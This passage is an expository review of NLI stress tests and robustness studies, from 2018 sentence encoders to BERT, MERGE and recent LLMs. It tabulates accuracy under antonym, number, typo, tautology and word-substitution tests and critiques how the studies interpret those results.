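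*p* ∧ *T* ≡ *p* and *h* ∧ *T* ≡ *h*

Adding a tautology to a sentence does not change when the sentence is true, so the correct label (entailment, contradiction or neutral) stays the same.

- The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise.

In the negation test, the pair with the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" keeps its label when the hypothesis becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The name "word overlap test" is slightly confusing, because this test lowers the overlap. The antonym and number tests contain the pairs with very high overlap.

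Adding a tautology such as "and true is true" doesn't logically change the label, but people might still find the sentences too strange to judge. When annotators labelled samples, their answers matched the original labels for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, which is similar to the agreement on MultiNLI. The team gives no figure for the negation test.

**Typos.** A program picks one word in the hypothesis and either swaps two adjacent letters ("athlete" becomes "athleet") or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. This method is adapted from Belinkov and Bisk's work on machine translation.

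### The scores

All six networks are sentence encoders, so none aligns the words of the two sentences. The team tested Nie and Bansal's network, an ensemble of gated-attention networks from the group behind KIM, a simpler network called RiverCorners, and InferSent. They also tested two baselines: BiLSTM, a plain recurrent network that processes each sentence in both directions, and CBOW, which adds up the word vectors and ignores word order.

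| Accuracy (%), matched sets | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated attention | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
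| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

(The numbers test has only one version. On the other tests, the mismatched scores are within about four points of these.)

Nie and Bansal's network has the highest MultiNLI score but the lowest score on four of the six tests. BiLSTM, which scores four points lower on MultiNLI, beats it by 10 points on word overlap and 12 on negation. The comparison may be a little unfair to Nie and Bansal's network, because the researchers designed the tests around its mistakes.

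### Antonyms: worse than guessing

Every correct answer in the antonym test is "contradiction", so a system's score is the share of pairs that it labels "contradiction". Random guessing would score 33%, but a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. Chance is therefore a poor baseline for this test, though Naik and colleagues describe the best score, 36.4%, as just above random performance. CBOW scored 6.3%, far below chance. It gave one of the two wrong answers 94% of the time, which random guessing over 1,561 pairs would virtually never produce.

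The team published the types of error for four of the networks. Combining these error types with the scores shows how often each network gave each answer.

| Share of all answers (%) | Contradiction (correct) | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 15 | 68 | 17 |
| Gated attention | 12 | 88 | <1 |
| RiverCorners | 36 | 42 | 21 |
| InferSent | 14 | 85 | <1 |

The likely cause is reliance on word overlap, which may also explain the high synonym scores on Breaking NLI. MultiNLI's antonym examples rarely expose this shortcut because people wrote their hypotheses freely and changed more than one word. The baselines averaged 67% on a small subset of MultiNLI pairs that annotators had marked as containing antonyms.

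The overlap between RiverCorners' correct answers and those of the gated-attention network suggests that RiverCorners is not guessing, even though it divides its answers fairly evenly. RiverCorners got about 568 of the 1,561 matched pairs right, and the gated-attention network got about 181. If their successes were unrelated, they would share about 66. They share 171, so RiverCorners got nearly every pair right that the weaker network did.

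Of the 84 different antonym pairs that both networks classified correctly, about 90% appear in MultiNLI's training data as contradictions, compared with 57% of the 617 that both misclassified. The antonyms that the weaker network classified correctly were nearly twice as frequent in the training data as those that only RiverCorners did, so RiverCorners seems able to learn antonyms from fewer examples.

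Naik and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed on antonyms they have seen but struggle to generalise. But both networks also got about 350 antonym pairs (57% of 617) wrong despite having seen them in contradictions. Training examples helped these sentence encoders much less than they helped ESIM on Breaking NLI, where accuracy passed 90% with five examples. This may be because ESIM compares aligned words directly, while a sentence encoder has to preserve the difference between "failure" and "success" in a vector that also represents the rest of the sentence.

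The type of antonym only partly explained the successes and failures. Complementary antonyms, where one of the two must apply, like "alive" and "dead", accounted for 99 of 100 sampled successes but also 73 of 100 failures. The other failures were mostly relational antonyms, such as "parent" and "child", and a few were gradable, such as "hot" and "cold".

### Numbers: two cues that give wrong answers

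The labels in the numbers test are balanced, so always giving the same answer scores 33%. All six networks scored below that. The best network on this test, BiLSTM, and the worst, Nie and Bansal's, made 4,337 errors in common. In 78% of them, both networks answered "entailment" for a neutral or contradictory pair, which again suggests that they rely on word overlap. Most of the other shared errors were entailment pairs that they labelled contradictions. Naik and colleagues suspect that the phrases "more than" and "less than" caused these errors, because crowd workers often used them to write contradictions.

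These two cues are enough to push a score well below chance. Suppose a system answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and "entailment" otherwise. It gets every entailment pair wrong because their hypotheses all contain one of the phrases, and every neutral pair wrong because their hypotheses normally contain neither. It gets half of the contradictions right, so it scores one in six, or about 17%. Nie and Bansal's 21.2% is not far above that, but the published errors are not detailed enough to show whether their network works this way.

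The weakness extends beyond sentences made by rule. Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *EQUATE*, tested nine published NLI models on a wider set of problems involving quantities, and on average the models did no better than always giving the most frequent label. A system that explicitly calculated with the quantities beat the best of the nine by 24.2 points on numerical reasoning but did 8.1 points worse on verbal reasoning.

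Relevant training data can greatly improve how a model handles numbers. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a dataset that crowd workers wrote to fool existing models. Adding it to the training data raised the score of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, from 62.1% to 80.6% on Naik and colleagues' numbers test, probably because roughly a third of the items in the dataset's first two rounds involve numbers. Reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts does not have the same effect. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a small network that learned to rely less on hypothesis-only cues. This network beat an ordinary version on tests of negation and word overlap, but both still struggled with numbers.

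### Typos: why averaging helps

With one misspelt word in the hypothesis, Nie and Bansal's network lost 23 points and InferSent lost 12, while the other four networks lost between three and six. Naik and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each network combines its word vectors into a sentence vector.

RiverCorners and BiLSTM average them. For a sentence of *n* words with vectors *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the sentence vector is

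*s* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

If a typo changes one word's vector from *w* to *w*′, *s* changes by only (*w*′ − *w*)/*n*, or a tenth of the difference in a ten-word sentence. In a recurrent network, the effect is somewhat larger because the typo also changes the vectors of nearby words. CBOW's sum dilutes the error in much the same way. InferSent instead takes the largest value at each position across the word vectors, so a single word can determine part of the result. The gated-attention network is protected in a different way, because it also builds word vectors from letters, and "athleet" shares most of its letters with "athlete".

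The team did not test this explanation with models that differ only in averaging. The closest comparison is between RiverCorners and InferSent, which both have a single recurrent layer. RiverCorners, which averages, lost 5 points and InferSent lost 12, but RiverCorners also has an attention mechanism that InferSent lacks.

The typo scores in the main results match those in the paper's appendix for letter swaps in nouns and adjectives only. When letters are swapped in words of any kind, the score of Nie and Bansal's network falls further, to 43.0%, while the scores of the three other published networks hardly change.

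Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same tests on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. Typos lowered these models' scores by 5 to 7 points, about as much as they had lowered those of the averaging networks. The newer models started with much higher scores, but even a single typo lowered them somewhat.

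### Added phrases: "neutral", not "contradiction"

The negation test lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. Naik and colleagues found that it increased wrong "neutral" answers but not wrong "contradiction" answers. Wrong "contradiction" answers should have increased if the networks had learned to associate "not" with contradiction, as Gururangan and colleagues' analysis of crowd workers' habits would suggest.

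The word overlap test serves as a control for the negation test because it adds a similar phrase without "not". That phrase lowered accuracy by 17 points on average, so only about 6 points of the drop in the negation test can come from "not", "false" and the one extra word. Most of that drop is therefore not due to negation.

The published figures for the word overlap test let readers calculate how many pairs each network wrongly labelled neutral and how many it got wrong in other ways.

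| Share of all pairs (%) | MultiNLI: wrong "neutral" | MultiNLI: other errors | Word overlap test: wrong "neutral" | Word overlap test: other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 9 | 17 | 23 | 30 |
| Gated attention | 9 | 18 | 35 | 6 |
| RiverCorners | 11 | 18 | 34 | 12 |
| InferSent | 10 | 19 | 43 | 7 |
| BiLSTM | 11 | 18 | 36 | 7 |
| CBOW | 12 | 24 | 35 | 12 |

For five of the six networks, wrong "neutral" answers accounted for the entire drop, and other errors became rarer. For Nie and Bansal's network, other errors increased nearly as much as wrong "neutral" answers.

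Naik and colleagues conclude that shared words are a strong signal for entailment, and that the networks default to "neutral" without that signal. This fits the results, but the added phrase also makes the hypothesis longer, and long hypotheses tend to be neutral in crowd-written data. The test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of lower word overlap.

Averaging, which helps with typos, may hurt models in the length test. Five copies of "and true is true" add twenty words to the premise, so if the original premise had twenty words, they make up half of the average. RiverCorners and BiLSTM lost 23 and 21 points on this test, while InferSent, which doesn't average, lost 12. Nie and Bansal's network lost the most, 26 points, so averaging can't be the only reason for the losses.

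Aspillaga and colleagues measured losses of only 2 or 3 points for the newer models on the length test. Adding a single tautology to the hypothesis caused larger losses.

| Accuracy (%), matched sets | MultiNLI | Length | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 83.7 | 61.2 | 57.3 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 87.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 87.5 | 64.3 | 59.0 |

Lost overlap is a less convincing explanation for these models. On the negation test, more than 90% of BERT's and XLNet's errors were entailment pairs labelled neutral, which is the error that lost overlap should cause. But 85% of RoBERTa's errors were the opposite, neutral pairs labelled entailment. Aspillaga and colleagues also added up to five copies of "and true is true" to the hypothesis. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies raised it again, almost to the original level.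 If lost overlap or extra length were the problem, five copies should lower accuracy more than one.

More varied training data didn't help either. With the *Adversarial NLI* data, RoBERTa's score rose from 61.9% to 62.2% on negation and fell from 67.9% to 67.4% on word overlap, although *Adversarial NLI* lists both among the tests for which the data seemed particularly useful.

Some large language models may indeed associate negation with contradiction. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, added one of six negated phrases to the hypotheses of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often. With worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step, its accuracy fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%. One of the six phrases, "and history never change", is ungrammatical and not a tautology, so adding it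 strictly changes entailment to neutral. But it affects about a sixth of the pairs, and only a third of those are entailments, so it can explain at most 6 of the 31 points that GPT-4 lost without examples.

### Training on a tautology

A network that has never seen a tautology may only need some examples. Naik and colleagues copied every training pair, added "and false is not true" to each copy's hypothesis, and retrained two networks on the original and altered pairs together. They then tested both networks on the same phrase and on a new one, "green is not red".

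| Accuracy (%), matched sets | MultiNLI | "false is not true" | "green is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, original | 70.2 | 51.4 | – |
| BiLSTM, retrained | 70.2 | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Nie and Bansal, original | 74.2 | 39.5 | – |
| Nie and Bansal, retrained | 66.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

BiLSTM almost fully recovered on the phrase it had seen, and *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) found that a few examples can be enough for this. But on the new phrase, BiLSTM scored 49.0%, slightly below its original score on the old one. It had learned to ignore a particular string of words rather than irrelevant additions in general. Naik and colleagues object that people ignore such phrases naturally, and that a model shouldn't need to train on each one.

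The experiment is an easy test for the network, though, because the same five words appear in half of the training pairs and the easiest thing to learn is to ignore them. Training on hundreds of different tautologies might have taught it something more general, but the team didn't try this.

The paper says that Nie and Bansal's network got worse on every test after retraining, but the paper's own figures show that it gained 10 points on the negation test and lost almost 8 on MultiNLI.

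*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) reports a similar experiment that added slang with no effect on the meaning, such as "no cap" or "tbh", to the end of the hypothesis. ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters, fell from 89.1% to 80.2% on SNLI, and its errors shifted towards "contradiction". After training on examples with added slang and other informal changes, it scored 89.4%. GPT-4o-mini lost less than two points without such training. ELECTRA-small's recovery has the same limitation as BiLSTM's, because the slang in its training data came from the same short list as the slang in the test.

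## Do newer models still fail at lexical inference?

On the single-word replacements in Breaking NLI, pretrained models matched human accuracy within about a year. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on Breaking NLI. The smaller model scored 92.2% and the larger one 94.2%, while Glockner and colleagues had reported human accuracy of 94.1%. But the ability was narrower than these scores suggest, since BERT missed nearly half of Naik and colleagues' antonyms, and similar models had trouble when the relation between two words depended on the rest of the sentence. There is less evidence on models from 2025 and 2026. It mostly concerns whether a model keeps its answer after a supposedly harmless change, and in one study the change was probably not harmless.

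### BERT on the 2018 test

BERT first learns from unlabelled text by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another in a document. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled pairs. Chien and Kalita also tested MT-DNN, a version of BERT with extra training on nine language tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI, matched | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.8 | 65.6 |
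| KIM | – | 83.5 |
| BERT base | 84.2 | 92.2 |
| BERT large | 85.8 | 94.2 |
| MT-DNN base | 84.2 | 92.9 |
| MT-DNN large | 86.7 | 94.8 |

The last column is slightly unfair to ESIM and KIM because Chien and Kalita copied those two scores from Glockner and colleagues, who had trained the networks on SNLI alone. ESIM trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI had reached 74.9%, still 17 points below the smaller BERT.

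Doubling the number of layers raised BERT's score by only two points. Chien and Kalita conclude that word meaning is fairly basic knowledge that doesn't need a deep network. Model size made more difference for sentence structure, which they tested with hypotheses that reuse the premise's words without following from it. For example, "The managers were advised by the athlete" does not entail "The managers advised the athlete". The smaller BERT got only 3.6% of such pairs right and the larger one 29.8%, so BERT still often took shared words as a sign of entailment. It did well on Breaking NLI because it had learned that certain differences between words outweigh the overlap.

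### Results by label

A program that always answers "contradiction" scores 87.4% on Breaking NLI, so BERT's overall accuracy alone is weak evidence that it can do lexical inference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) give results for each label in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*. They trained every model on SNLI, which also makes the comparison with ESIM fairer. In their table, GPT is OpenAI's original 2018 model, and ELMo is an earlier pretrained network that gives ESIM word vectors that vary with context. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

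| Accuracy (%) | 982 entailments | 47 neutrals | 7,164 contradictions | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 99.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 53 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 98.2 | 8.5 | 48.8 | 54 |
| KIM | 97.3 | 12.8 | 79.0 | 81 |
| GPT | 84.9 | 51.1 | 72.6 | 74 |
| BERT | 98.0 | 26 | 93.0 | 93 |

BERT got 98% of the entailments right, so it wasn't just answering "contradiction" more often. If entailments and contradictions each counted for half, BERT would score about 95%, compared with 73% for ESIM and 50% for the constant answer. There are too few neutral pairs to conclude much about any model from them.

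ESIM's total is 13 points lower here than in Glockner and colleagues' experiment, although both groups trained it on SNLI. Two training runs of the same network can evidently score very differently on this set, so a gap of a few points between two systems is weak evidence that one is better. BERT's lead over ESIM is much larger, at 40 points.

The precision figures in the same paper show how the models labeled the contradictions they missed. ESIM labeled about 86% of them entailment, as a system relying on word overlap would. GPT labeled at least 85% of its misses neutral. It apparently detected that the sentences differed but didn't treat the difference as a contradiction, which is an error because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene.

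Some of the remaining errors may come from inconsistent labels in the test set. Li and colleagues found a premise about a market woman surrounded by "onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans, and many other things". The dataset labels the pair neutral when carrots replace the tomatoes but a contradiction when pumpkins do, so a system that treats both replacements alike must get one wrong. The best models now match the estimate of human performance, so the test set can hardly rank them any more.

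### Swapping premise and hypothesis

"A man is walking a poodle" entails "A man is walking a dog" but not the reverse, so a model that has learned the relation should stop answering "entailment" when the sentences are swapped. In the swapping test, a small drop in the number of "entailment" answers therefore counts against the model.

The swap test fails with synonyms, since "happy" and "joyful" entail each other. Li and colleagues checked the 982 entailment pairs in Breaking NLI by hand and found that 950 were paraphrases, while entailment held in only one direction for the other 32. On those 32, the swap changed the models' accuracy as follows.

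| Model | Fall in "entailment" answers (points) | Pairs out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97 | 31 |
| GPT | 84 | 27 |
| KIM | 78 | 25 |
| ESIM | 25 | 8 |

On the 950 paraphrases, BERT's accuracy changed by less than one point, so it wasn't simply reacting to the new order. ESIM still predicted "entailment" for most of the one-way pairs, which again suggests it was measuring overlap.

Thirty-two pairs is a very small sample, and the fall doesn't show whether a model's new answer was the correct "neutral" or "contradiction". Glockner and colleagues meant Breaking NLI to test broader terms as well as synonyms, but fewer than one in 250 of its pairs requires a system to know which of two words is broader. The high scores are therefore evidence of how models handle synonyms and words that exclude each other, but almost no evidence of how they handle pairs like "dog" and "animal".

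### What pretraining adds

ESIM got only 40% of contradictions right when SNLI contained no example of the two words being mutually exclusive. BERT, fine-tuned on the same SNLI pairs, got 93% of all contradictions right, so it must have learned much of the necessary knowledge before fine-tuning.

A model can acquire this knowledge by learning to fill in hidden words. To complete "She flew from India to ___", it does best if it has learned that another country is likely and that India is not. Ordinary text contains many sentences that list, contrast or connect two members of a class, and nobody has to label them. GloVe vectors also come from a large body of text, but each word gets only one vector. BERT computes a new vector for a word in every sentence, based on the surrounding words, so it can represent how two words in the same input relate. Chien and Kalita also credit pretraining with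 the improvement, although they ran no experiment to isolate its effect.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining on more text does not fully explain BERT's advantage. ELMo was also pretrained, but it raised ESIM's score on contradictions by only two points. GPT did no better on contradictions than a sentence encoder without a pretrained language model, which scored 73.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that BERT owes some of its advantage to its second exercise, because judging whether two sentences belong together involves comparing words across them. But BERT differs from GPT in other ways, including its use of the words on both sides of a gap, so comparing the two models cannot confirm this explanation.

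Pretraining and WordNet supply partly different knowledge. BERT recognised that a "sun-lit" neighbourhood isn't a "moon-lit" one, a pair that WordNet lacks. It also told North Korean from South Korean. KIM failed there, even though WordNet links "north" and "south", because its alignment step gave the pair too little weight. But KIM usually did better than BERT when WordNet listed the relation. BERT missed the contradiction, for example, when two people "inside" a café became two people "outside" it.

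Naik and colleagues' antonym test, on which doubtful labels limit even a perfect system to about 86%, shows how much was still missing.

| Antonyms caught (%) | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 30.4 | 25.1 |
| ESIM | 32.0 | 26.5 |
| KIM | 49.1 | 42.6 |
| BERT | 56.1 | 48.2 |
| Either BERT or KIM | 65.2 | 58.0 |

BERT identified 93% of the contradictions in one set and about half in the antonym set, though both sets replace a single word with an incompatible one. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is the antonym set's wider vocabulary, which comes from whatever nouns and adjectives occur in MultiNLI rather than from short closed lists.

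### When the sentence changes the relation

In Breaking NLI, the two differing words alone nearly always determine the answer, which is why a few WordNet rules did so well. One rule, that replacing a word with a broader term gives an entailment, does not hold in general. "Some dogs chased a cat" entails "Some animals chased a cat", but "All dogs chased a cat" does not entail "All animals chased a cat". After "all", a narrower term gives the entailment instead, so "All dogs chased a cat" entails "All small dogs chased a cat". Logicians call this property of a position its monotonicity, which is upward if the position allows a broader term and downward if it allows a narrower one.

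Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, built two test sets for this kind of reasoning and six for elementary logic such as negation, counting and comparison. Each set covers a semantic fragment, a small piece of English whose meaning a formal system can describe completely. For monotonicity, they listed the upward and downward positions for 14 quantifiers, such as "every", "no" and "at most 4". They also ordered words by breadth, such as poodle, dog, mammal, animal. A grammar then produced sentences, and an algorithm replaced words and derived the labels. The labels follow from the rules rather than human judgment, so the doubts about Naik and colleagues' antonym labels don't apply.

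Models trained on the standard NLI datasets, including BERT, did poorly on the fragments. After a few minutes of further training on the fragments, a BERT-based model mastered all eight and kept its scores on the standard datasets. The failure was therefore easy to fix, but it is less clear whether the model would apply "every" correctly to words it hadn't seen in that training. The monotonicity sentences use a vocabulary of 119 words, so a model can learn how each quantifier behaves with those particular words.

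Verbs are also difficult because their meaning depends on the nouns around them. "Bezos runs Amazon" entails "Bezos leads Amazon", and "My mac runs macOS" entails "My mac executes macOS", but swapping "leads" and "executes" breaks both entailments. In *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context*, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) tested RoBERTa on two datasets of such sentence pairs, Levy/Holt and SherLIiC, where the only task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second.

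They compared two methods. In the ordinary one, RoBERTa receives both sentences and a classifier gives the answer. In the other, a program inserts the sentences into a pattern such as "*hypothesis* because *premise*", and RoBERTa judges whether the result makes sense. The program also tries patterns that would fit if there were no entailment, such as "It is not sure that *hypothesis* just because *premise*". If *m*⁺ is the highest probability that any of the first patterns makes sense, and *m*⁻ the highest for any of the second, the score is

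*s* = *m*⁺ − *m*⁻

and the system answers "entailment" when *s* exceeds a threshold chosen on separate data.

| RoBERTa large (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt, ordinary classifier | 73.5 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Levy/Holt, patterns | 84.8 | 70.1 | 76.7 |
| SherLIiC, ordinary classifier | 60.5 | 85.5 | 70.9 |
| SherLIiC, patterns | 66.0 | 80.8 | 72.6 |

The best earlier system on SherLIiC had an F1 of 60.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the system's "entailment" answers that are right, and recall, the share of true entailments that it finds. RoBERTa scored considerably higher, but about a third of the entailments it predicted were still wrong.

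In one familiar-looking error, a smaller RoBERTa with an ordinary classifier accepted that "Ford awarded him the medal" entails "Ford was awarded a medal", which shares most of its words. Other errors have more to do with knowledge of events. Every method wrongly accepted that if Polk negotiated with Britain, he made peace with it, and that if a team was playing a match, it was winning. Schmitt and Schütze observe that the models have trouble telling situations with an open outcome from those with a certain one.

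These F1 scores can't be converted to accuracy on Breaking NLI, and the models had only 4,388 training pairs for one collection and 797 for the other, so more data might have helped. Still, the comparison with BERT's 94% suggests that recognizing when two nouns exclude each other may be the easy part of lexical inference.

All this evidence is at least five years old, and newer claims sometimes rely on it. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models do well at NLI within the domain of their training data but quickly lose accuracy outside it. The NLI studies he cites date from 2019 to 2024, and the newest gives that claim little support. In it, Sadat and Caragea tested inference between sentences from computer science papers, and RoBERTa lost only about two points when they tested it on a different subfield. Experts reached an F1 of 89, well above RoBERTa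 at 77 and Llama-2 at 52, but Llama-2 is long out of date.

### MERGE: the same replacement in both sentences

Zgreabăn and colleagues built MERGE in 2025 to answer a common objection to tests such as Breaking NLI, which is that a model may fail simply because items designed to defeat its shortcuts are unusually hard. MERGE leaves the shortcuts in place. It replaces a word that occurs in both premise and hypothesis with the same new word, so the logical relation, sentence structure and word overlap stay the same.

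If the premise says that a girl is carrying a box and the hypothesis that a girl is carrying something, "girl" might become "woman" in both. The method works in four steps:

1. A program finds the nouns, verbs and adjectives that the two sentences share.
2. It hides one of them and has several pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, each propose 200 words for the gap.
3. It keeps a proposal only if the model considers it more probable than the original word, if it belongs to the same word class, and if it doesn't already occur in the sentence.
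4. It discards any word that doesn't pass for both premise and hypothesis.

The ban on replacement words already in the sentence protects the label. For example, suppose the premise is "two poodles and a boy swim" and the hypothesis is "only one boy swims". Changing "boy" to "poodle" would turn an entailment into a contradiction. The ban would still allow "dog", which has the same effect, but such cases seem to be rare. In a final check of 100 variants from each of the three datasets (SNLI and the two halves of MultiNLI), one of the researchers found none in which the original reasoning no longer held. The few rejected variants only sounded odd. The replacements in MERGE therefore almost always keep the label, so a wrong answer is generally the model's error.

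The researchers kept only items with at least 20 variants, which left 2,222 from SNLI and 7,679 from MultiNLI. They tested older models fine-tuned on NLI data, including BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They also tested two large language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with six worked examples in the prompt.

The models were nearly as accurate on individual variants as on the original items. When a model got the original right, it also got 97% of the variants right. Zgreabăn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models generalise poorly, because they use a stricter measure that counts an item as solved only if the model gets at least a share *t* of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when *t* was about 50% or lower. At 60% and above, they fell significantly below it, and the two large language models fell especially steeply.

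That 50% is less bad than it sounds. Averaged over all values of *t* from 0 to 100%, the strict score equals the ordinary accuracy on variants. So if variants are on average as easy as originals, the strict score must start above the original accuracy and fall below it as *t* rises, unless the model gets all or none of each item's variants right. Even a slightly inconsistent model's strict score will cross the original accuracy somewhere in the middle.

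Take two models that each get 90 of 100 original items right.

| | Items with all variants right | With half right | With none right | Solved at *t* = 50% | Solved at *t* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 85 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

Models A and B both get 90% of the variants right and drop below 90% just after *t* = 50%, but B drops twice as far as A. The crossing point shows that a model is inconsistent, but not how inconsistent. The highest thresholds are also strict. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each variant right would get all 20 right for only 54% of items.

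MERGE shows that the models' answers depend somewhat on which words fill a sentence, even when those words don't affect the inference. At strict thresholds, verbs tended to cause more trouble than nouns or adjectives, at least in MultiNLI and for the one model the researchers examined closely. Consistency dropped, but average accuracy barely fell.

MERGE also differs from Breaking NLI because it tests invariance. A model can handle every variant without knowing how "girl" and "woman" are related, because it never has to compare them. It can also use the shortcuts, which MERGE keeps. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 57% of the SNLI variants right, compared with 33% for guessing. Passing or failing MERGE is therefore weak evidence about a model's lexical knowledge.

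### Word substitution in six languages

In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) also replaced words with BERT's suggestions, but without MERGE's safeguards. Most of their study concerns law. For comparison, they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast commercial model Google released in 2024, on XNLI, a set of MultiNLI-style pairs in 15 languages. They used 200 pairs in each of six languages and repeated the test 25 times.

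On the original pairs, Gemini scored 73% in English and Spanish, 70% in Greek, 69% in French, 67% in Bulgarian and 56% in Thai. After a program replaced each word piece with a probability of 15%, accuracy fell in every language, and the six scores were within four points of each other. Gemini now answered "neutral" for most pairs in every language except Thai. Ioannou and colleagues take this as a sign of vulnerability and suggest that language models default to a safe answer when uncertain.

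A simpler explanation is that the substitutions can change a sentence's meaning. The researchers describe the substitutes as semantically similar, but BERT proposes words that fit the context, and "guitar" fits after "The man is holding a" just as well as "saxophone" does. Glockner and colleagues produced contradictions by swapping words that fit the same context. In a pair with 20 word pieces, the program replaces three on average and leaves the pair unchanged only 4% of the time. It also treats each occurrence separately, so "saxophone" may become "guitar" in the premise but stay the same in the hypothesis.

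Such changes break entailments, and they can also break contradictions if the premise and hypothesis no longer concern the same thing. In both cases, "neutral" may well be the correct new label, and a model that interpreted every word correctly would move towards it as Gemini did. Someone would have to relabel the altered pairs to find out how much of the fall comes from Gemini's errors. Until then, the result is not evidence that the model fails at lexical inference.

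The researchers also tested a newer model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on multiple-choice questions from law exams. Word substitution lowered its accuracy, while randomly inserted letters left its English score unchanged and lowered its German score by four points. Here too, the substitutions may have lowered accuracy by changing the meaning of the questions, which a stray letter seldom does.

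### "Lexical" perturbations that are spelling errors

The newest study, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses "lexical" in another sense. The researchers replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, swapped adjacent letters or inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". They never deliberately replaced one word with another, and none of their four benchmarks is an NLI set. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA and HellaSwag test everyday knowledge, and GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems.

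The table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks when the program altered 10% of the words.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
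| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026, lost more with extended reasoning than without it. The open models lost the most in mathematics. Swapped letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, while fillers lowered it by half a point. By contrast, the networks of 2018 lost 17 points when Naik and colleagues added "and true is true", although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

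A typo normally leaves the right answer unchanged, since a reader can tell what "porblem" means, but mathematics may be an exception. The program changes a random character in each selected word, and if that word is a number, swapping its digits can turn 48 into 84 and change the answer. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the GSM8K failures to numbers. They interpret this as a loss of information that the model cannot recover from the rest of the question, but if the program altered digits in a question, the answer marked correct may no longer have been right. The losses on the other three benchmarks are easier to trust.

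The researchers attribute the damage to subword tokenisation. They argue that the unusual pieces of a misspelt word attract a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each piece of the input affects the others. To rule out the effect of longer input, they tested Llama on 500 GSM8K questions with either typos or harmless padding of equal length. Accuracy was 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 66.2% with padding, a difference of only ten questions. It was 68.2% with swapped letters, higher than with padding, although the same model had scored 42.0% with swapped letters at the same noise rate in the main experiment. This control therefore gives only weak support for the tokenisation explanation. A regression on 4,160 examples gives stronger support, since the degree of fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a right answer became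 wrong.

In another experiment, they repaired parts of the model's processing while leaving the typos in the text. Restoring the clean attention weights made Llama do even worse, because it attended closely to the wrong word pieces. Restoring the vectors of the correct words recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both recovered 71%. These figures come from only 100 questions and have wide margins of error, but they fit the observation that spell-checking and step-by-step prompting didn't reliably help.

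### Current models on the 2018 sets

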